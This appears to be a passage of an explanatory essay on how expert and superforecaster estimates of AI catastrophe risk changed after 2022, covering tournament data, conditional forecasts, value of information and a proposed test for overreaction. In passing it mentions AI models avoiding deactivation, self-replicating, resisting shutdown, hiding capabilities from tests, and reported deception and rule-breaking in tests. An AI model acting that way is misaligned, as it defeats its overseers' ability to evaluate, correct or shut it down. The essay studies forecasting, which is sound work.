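Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Neither group underestimated technology in general, since both were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The four errors about AI are not independent, because all of them result from language models improving faster than expected.

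Such surprises permit large legitimate revisions. Under the limit on how far one event can raise a credence, a superforecaster at the median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 could have raised that estimate to as much as 16% on the Olympiad result alone. The sensible revision is surely much smaller, since a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will kill everyone. But a forecaster who raised her estimate severalfold after 2022 could at least cite real surprises.

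The tournament teams argued mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The scored questions bear on the first dispute but hardly on the second. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no reliable link between a person's short-range accuracy and their view of the long-range risk. The experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to prefer their timelines, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 3% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

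### A panel that answered twice

The institute's newer panel comes closest to what the drift test needs. Experts and superforecasters forecast the size of AI's effect on society in 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each participant spread their probability over the levels, which gives an expected level for each forecast.

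The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Conservation of expected evidence applies directly because the target date stayed fixed, the same people answered, and the figures are means of expected values.

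About 74% of the panel ended within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. In a panel of 264, that is about 40 large rises and 29 large falls, a split that could easily occur by chance if both were equally likely. The averages are more informative because they also include the many small changes. The spread of the changes implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points, so if all 264 forecasters were independent, the standard error of their average change would be only about 0.05 points. But they read the same news, and if their changes had a correlation of just 0.1, the panel would be equivalent to only about ten independent forecasters. The standard error would then be nearly 0.3 points, which is larger than the experts' rise.

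There are still reasons to suspect underreaction. The superforecasters, who had been more surprised by AI progress since 2022, moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. This pattern would be expected if the superforecasters had started too low and were catching up. The panel's short-range forecasts also suggest underreaction. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can finish 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, eight months later. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

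A single upward revision can't show that the panel underreacted, though, because the nine months between the rounds may really have brought surprising progress. If the panel had underreacted, its estimates would keep rising at later rounds in response to news it had already thought likely. The panel also began in 2025, so even clear underreaction would be evidence about how forecasters treat AI progress in general, and only indirectly about what they did after GPT-4.

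The same rise in expected impact can also come with different changes in the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI at impact level 10 would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and that AI at any lower level would carry none. If she moves 10 percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 10, her expected level rises by 0.20 and her catastrophe estimate rises by one percentage point. If she moves 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8, her expected level also rises by 0.20, but her catastrophe estimate doesn't change. The matched averages don't distinguish between these cases.

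People who expect AI to have a larger effect do not necessarily expect a worse one. The superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's importance the most, and in the 2026 round 69.8% of them thought its effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public.

### What forecasting platforms recorded

An online forecasting platform, where people can revise their predictions whenever they like, could in principle supply the continuous series that the surveys lack. Hadshar reports figures from Metaculus, the best-known platform, from around the time of the tournament. They were 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction, roughly two and five times the superforecasters' medians. But no public platform seems to have such a series for AI catastrophe with stable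 wording from 2022 to 2026, which would be needed to trace how forecasts changed.

Grace and colleagues report that Metaculus's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. This eight-year shift fits the general pattern of shortening timelines, but forecasters join and leave Metaculus, so it may partly reflect a change in who was forecasting. People who began forecasting AI after using ChatGPT probably differ from those who were already doing it.

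A risk series would also be affected by changing membership, but the forecasters' incentives would be a worse problem. Platforms reward accuracy with points and reputation, which are worthless to a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction. A forecaster who cares about her score therefore does best to answer close to zero whatever she believes, and if many do so, the platform's figure could stay near 2% however alarming the news. Following only the accounts that had forecast before November 2022 and stayed active would solve the membership problem but not the incentive problem, which is one reason the tournament's organisers had people predict one another's answers.

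## Forecasts that say in advance how they would change

If a researcher says only that the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, she can give almost any other number next year and attribute the change to something that happened in between. Others can check more if she also says now how particular events would change her estimate.

Suppose that in 2022 she gave a model as capable as GPT-4 a 20% chance of appearing by the following spring, and wrote down that its appearance would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. The model appears, and she raises her estimate to 30%. By her own earlier standard, half of that 20-point rise was the right response to the model. The other 10 points came from other news, from fright, or from realising that 20% had been too low an estimate of catastrophe given such a model. The onlooker no longer has to judge how strongly GPT-4 counted as evidence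 of catastrophe, which people dispute, because she judged it herself before the model's appearance could sway her.

If the model appears, her possible later estimates should average 20%, but the one she reaches may be higher or lower depending on what else happens.

### Checking that the numbers agree

Write $U$ for the catastrophe and $c$ for the event that might change her mind. Conservation of expected evidence requires

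$$P(U) = P(c)\,P(U \mid c) + P(\text{not } c)\,P(U \mid \text{not } c)$$

The researcher's numbers pass this check if she also says she would drop to 7.5% without the new model, since 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%. A colleague puts the risk at 5%, gives the model a 40% chance of appearing and says it would raise his estimate to 20%. His numbers fail because the futures with the model already contribute 0.4 × 20%, or 8%, so his estimate for the remaining futures would have to be −5%, which is impossible for a probability.

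### Twenty-two forecasters in the spring of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute collected hundreds of conditional forecasts while the 2023 rise was under way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, an *adversarial collaboration* in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. Eleven participants, many of them safety researchers, were worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than \$1 trillion a year.

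The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. This well-informed group became slightly less worried during the same weeks that Hinton left Google and the extinction statement appeared.

One person's drop from 60% to 30% accounts for more than half of the group's total decline. That person and two others cited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Another person went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, which is a change in their view of a takeover's effects rather than its likelihood. If GPT-4 had frightened these people in March, some of the decline could be due to that fear fading, but they mostly gave other reasons.

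One sceptic, whose estimate started at one in a hundred million, saw perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," they reasoned, and raised it tenfold. That increase is right if the estimate would otherwise have risen to about 19 times its original value, because the average of 1 and 19 is 10.

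Two months of argument brought the groups' views hardly any closer, though each could summarise the other's case well. Mixed results are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it covered described some change of belief after a collaboration, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What one answer is worth

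The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on 37 of them, all but one resolving by 2030. For each, they estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then used the formula above to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. This makes the coherence check lenient, since a set of answers fails only if the calculated probability is below 0% or above 100%. Only six of the 647 sets still failed after the organisers had asked people to revise incoherent answers.

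To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve her forecast of catastrophe. If the answer moves her from $p$ to $q$, the improvement as she then judges it is

$$D(q,p) = q\log_{10}\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is zero if she doesn't move, and it grows as $q$ gets further from $p$. The value of information is the average over both possible answers:

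$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } c),P(U)\big)$$

One crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". A worried participant with the alias Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of a "yes" on this crux at 31.5%. A yes would take her to 30.5%, and a no to 19.4%. Her numbers pass the coherence check, and the crux is worth

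$$0.315 \times 0.0066 + 0.685 \times 0.0016 \approx 0.0032$$

An oracle who told Yael whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.234 on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 1.4% as much. That was also the worried group's median for this question. The result is similar when measured by movement, since Yael should expect this crux to produce only about 1.5% of all the movement her estimate will make before she learns the outcome.

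Many cruxes made no difference to the forecast of the person answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, includes a sceptic called Eve. She put the risk at 3% whether or not AI came to play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and a security breach killed or injured at least a hundred people. This answer still commits her, because if those events happen and she then says 6%, she will need some other reason for the increase.

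Among the questions resolving by 2030, the one each group found most informative was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from hearing that the median superforecaster's estimate had reached 5%. The worried group would learn most from hearing that at least three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, had halved their estimates. Participants probably treated such a change as a sign that good evidence had appeared. But such a forecast is a poor test of how someone handles evidence, because it relies on other people to evaluate that evidence.

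### Why the gap would barely close

The METR question was also the best at reducing disagreement between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Yael and a sceptic called Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance, and would move to 0.22% on a yes and 0.196% on a no. The gap between the two, now 22.7 points, would widen to about 30.3 points on a yes, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, and narrow to 19.2 points on a no.

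Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise probability of 22% for a yes and report that the gap would shrink on average by 1.2 points, or about 5%, to 21.5 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of only about 1.0 point. To get the published figure, they seem to have taken a percentage they had calculated on a logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in points.

Conservation of expected evidence helps explain why the reduction is so small. On average, Yael can't expect her own estimate to change, and given her probabilities she should expect Blake's to hardly change either, so she should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake should expect it to fall to 20.9, because he thinks a reassuring answer is more likely than she does. If they agreed on how likely the dangerous capabilities are, neither could expect the answer to narrow the gap by more than a tiny amount.

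Forecasts can move substantially even when they are expected to converge only a little. Yael's, for example, would still rise by 7.6 points or fall by 3.5. For at least half the people in each group, the best crux for them personally was worth 5 to 10% as much as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues give the equivalent for a worried participant at 25%, who would have a 20% chance of dropping to about 6% and an 80% chance of rising to about 30%, so a steep fall by one such person would not be strange.

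A large rise across both groups would be much stranger. No single event on the list would have taken the worried group's median above 40%, the figure for a war between major powers, or the sceptics' median above about 1.5%. If the medians stood at 60% and 5% by 2030, several listed events might have happened together, a case the organisers didn't ask about. Otherwise, something nobody had foreseen must have happened, or the participants must have misjudged in 2023 how they would react.

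### How well people predict their own reactions

Some of the project's own participants misjudged how their estimates would change. Worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. Their median was 21% whether or not the US government required testing of AI systems before release. Yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers and the public were paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues think these answers look inconsistent. A partial defence is that a law passed by 2030 might be a sign that AI had become alarming, which would offset the law's benefit.

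The time people spent thinking also made a large difference. One question was about two AI-caused disasters within three years of each other, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour's thought, it was 17%, below the 25% they had started from. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. If one of these people later departed from a ten-minute answer, that would be only weak evidence of overreaction.

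People can also read the same wording and imagine different events. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture a system fighting off governments, while a sceptic pictures something that barely meets the definition. Only one version will occur, and either person could then depart from their earlier forecast without having made a mistake.

A worried participant called Ume had the largest update in the unexpected direction on the METR question. Ume would have dropped from 60% to 3% if the answer was yes, because Ume reasoned that a hostile system capable of all this would probably not reveal it in a test. This view is coherent as long as Ume's estimate would rise to about 64% if the answer was no.

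### The cruxes by late 2026

One of the 37 events already seems to have happened. The participants had estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, the Collatz conjecture or an open problem on David Hilbert's list. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is on Hilbert's list and is also a Millennium Prize problem. The median estimate for such an event had been 10% in the worried group and 20% among the sceptics.

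Neither group expected it to change their estimates much. The worried group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. Christiano has named AI's mathematical results as one reason for his growing concern. A typical participant in the 2023 project who now gave that reason for a large rise in their estimate would contradict their own forecast, unless the speed and number of the results had surprised them more than any single proof.

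The METR question is harder to judge. By late 2026 developers and government testers had reported models that deceived people or broke rules in tests. Such a model is closer to one that could evade its operators. But the answer is yes only if an evaluator concludes that models have all three abilities under realistic conditions, and rule-breaking alone doesn't establish that.

Yael's forecast limits how far such partial evidence should move her. If the evidence raised her probability of a yes from 31.5% to 60%, and had no other bearing on the risk, her estimate of catastrophe should be about 26%. Nobody seems to have published a second round with the same 22 people, so outsiders can't check whether she or the others changed their estimates as they said they would.

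### Slow and rapid progress

A larger set of conditional forecasts comes from the panel that answered twice about AI's impact on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, that asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents gave one answer assuming slow progress, with AI in 2030 only a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI by then able to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

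| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose an expert's own answers match these medians and, for simplicity, that progress must be either slow or rapid. The probability she gives to rapid progress determines both her current estimate for 2100 and how much it should change when she learns which occurs.

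| Her chance of rapid progress | Her estimate today | If progress is rapid | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | Rises by 7.2 points | Falls by 0.8 points |
| 25% | 4% | Rises by 6 points | Falls by 2 points |
| 50% | 6% | Rises by 4 points | Falls by 4 points |

If progress is rapid and 2030 ends without a catastrophe, the forecaster should be at about 9%, not 10%, because one of the ten percentage points covered the risk in years that have now passed. If she had started at 4%, she would have more than doubled her estimate, as she said in advance she would, though a journalist might call it panic. If she went to 30% instead, about 21 points would need another explanation.

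For this survey, the institute doesn't report how likely respondents thought each scenario was, so nobody can calculate their overall estimate from the results. Even if it also reported the median probability for each scenario, an overall estimate calculated from the medians could be far off, as an example with three invented forecasters shows.

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
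|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 60% | 24.4% |
| B | 2% | 3% | 10% | 2.1% |
| C | 8% | 10% | 20% | 8.4% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 20% | 8.4% |

Combining the first three medians gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%, less than half the true median of 8.4%. The 2% is B's figure, while the 0.2 and 10% are C's, so no one in the group holds all three estimates.

In the 2023 project, the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe was 22% if Taiwan and China were in armed conflict by 2030, and 10% if they weren't. Both figures are below the group's starting median of 25%, and no one person could coherently hold all three estimates.

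### A test for the next surge

An organisation that wants to find out whether the next surge of worry is an overreaction would have to start collecting forecasts before it happens. It could ask the same few hundred people every six months for the chance of one precisely defined catastrophe by a fixed year. Asking on regular dates would keep alarming news from affecting who gives a new estimate and when. The organisers would also need to follow up with people who had lost interest, since some of them may have stopped worrying.

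At each round, participants would also consider a dozen or so events that might happen soon, and estimate the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. They should give all three numbers directly, because the coherence check wouldn't test anything if the last one were calculated from the others. They should be told to take into account everything else the event would reveal about the world, and be given more than ten minutes. Some questions should be about when advanced AI will arrive and others about how dangerous it would be, since news like the release of GPT-4 may mostly affect estimates of when it will arrive.

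The definitions have to be exact and fixed beforehand, or each forecaster could decide afterwards whether the event had happened. The 2026 panel had forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because the company had already released the models.

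When one of the events did happen, or its deadline passed, the organisers would compare each person's next estimate with the one they had recorded for that outcome:

$$e = p_{\text{after}} - P(U \mid \text{what happened})$$

$e$ should average zero over many separate events for people who judged the events' meaning correctly and then responded as planned. For the researcher who planned to go to 20% after GPT-4 but went to 30%, $e$ is 10 points. If people like her tend to return to about 20% over the next few rounds, fear probably raised their forecasts temporarily. If they stay near 30%, they more likely think their recorded forecasts were too low, as Carlsmith came to think of his 2021 estimate.

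Comparing a person's later estimate with the forecast she recorded in advance can distinguish learning the right amount from making a late correction, which the later estimate alone cannot do. Her later estimate would be near the forecast if she had learned the right amount, and well above it if she had corrected late.

People who remember their recorded forecasts might repeat them just to look consistent. To detect this, the organisers could ask a randomly chosen half of the panel for conditional forecasts and the other half only for plain estimates. If the two halves reacted differently on average to the same event, writing down conditional forecasts probably changed how people responded.

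A dozen events spread over several years would also provide more than one surprise to learn from, whereas GPT-4's release was a single surprise that everyone experienced at the same time. Some of the events should have a good chance of happening within a year, so the organisers can make their first comparisons before the next surge begins.
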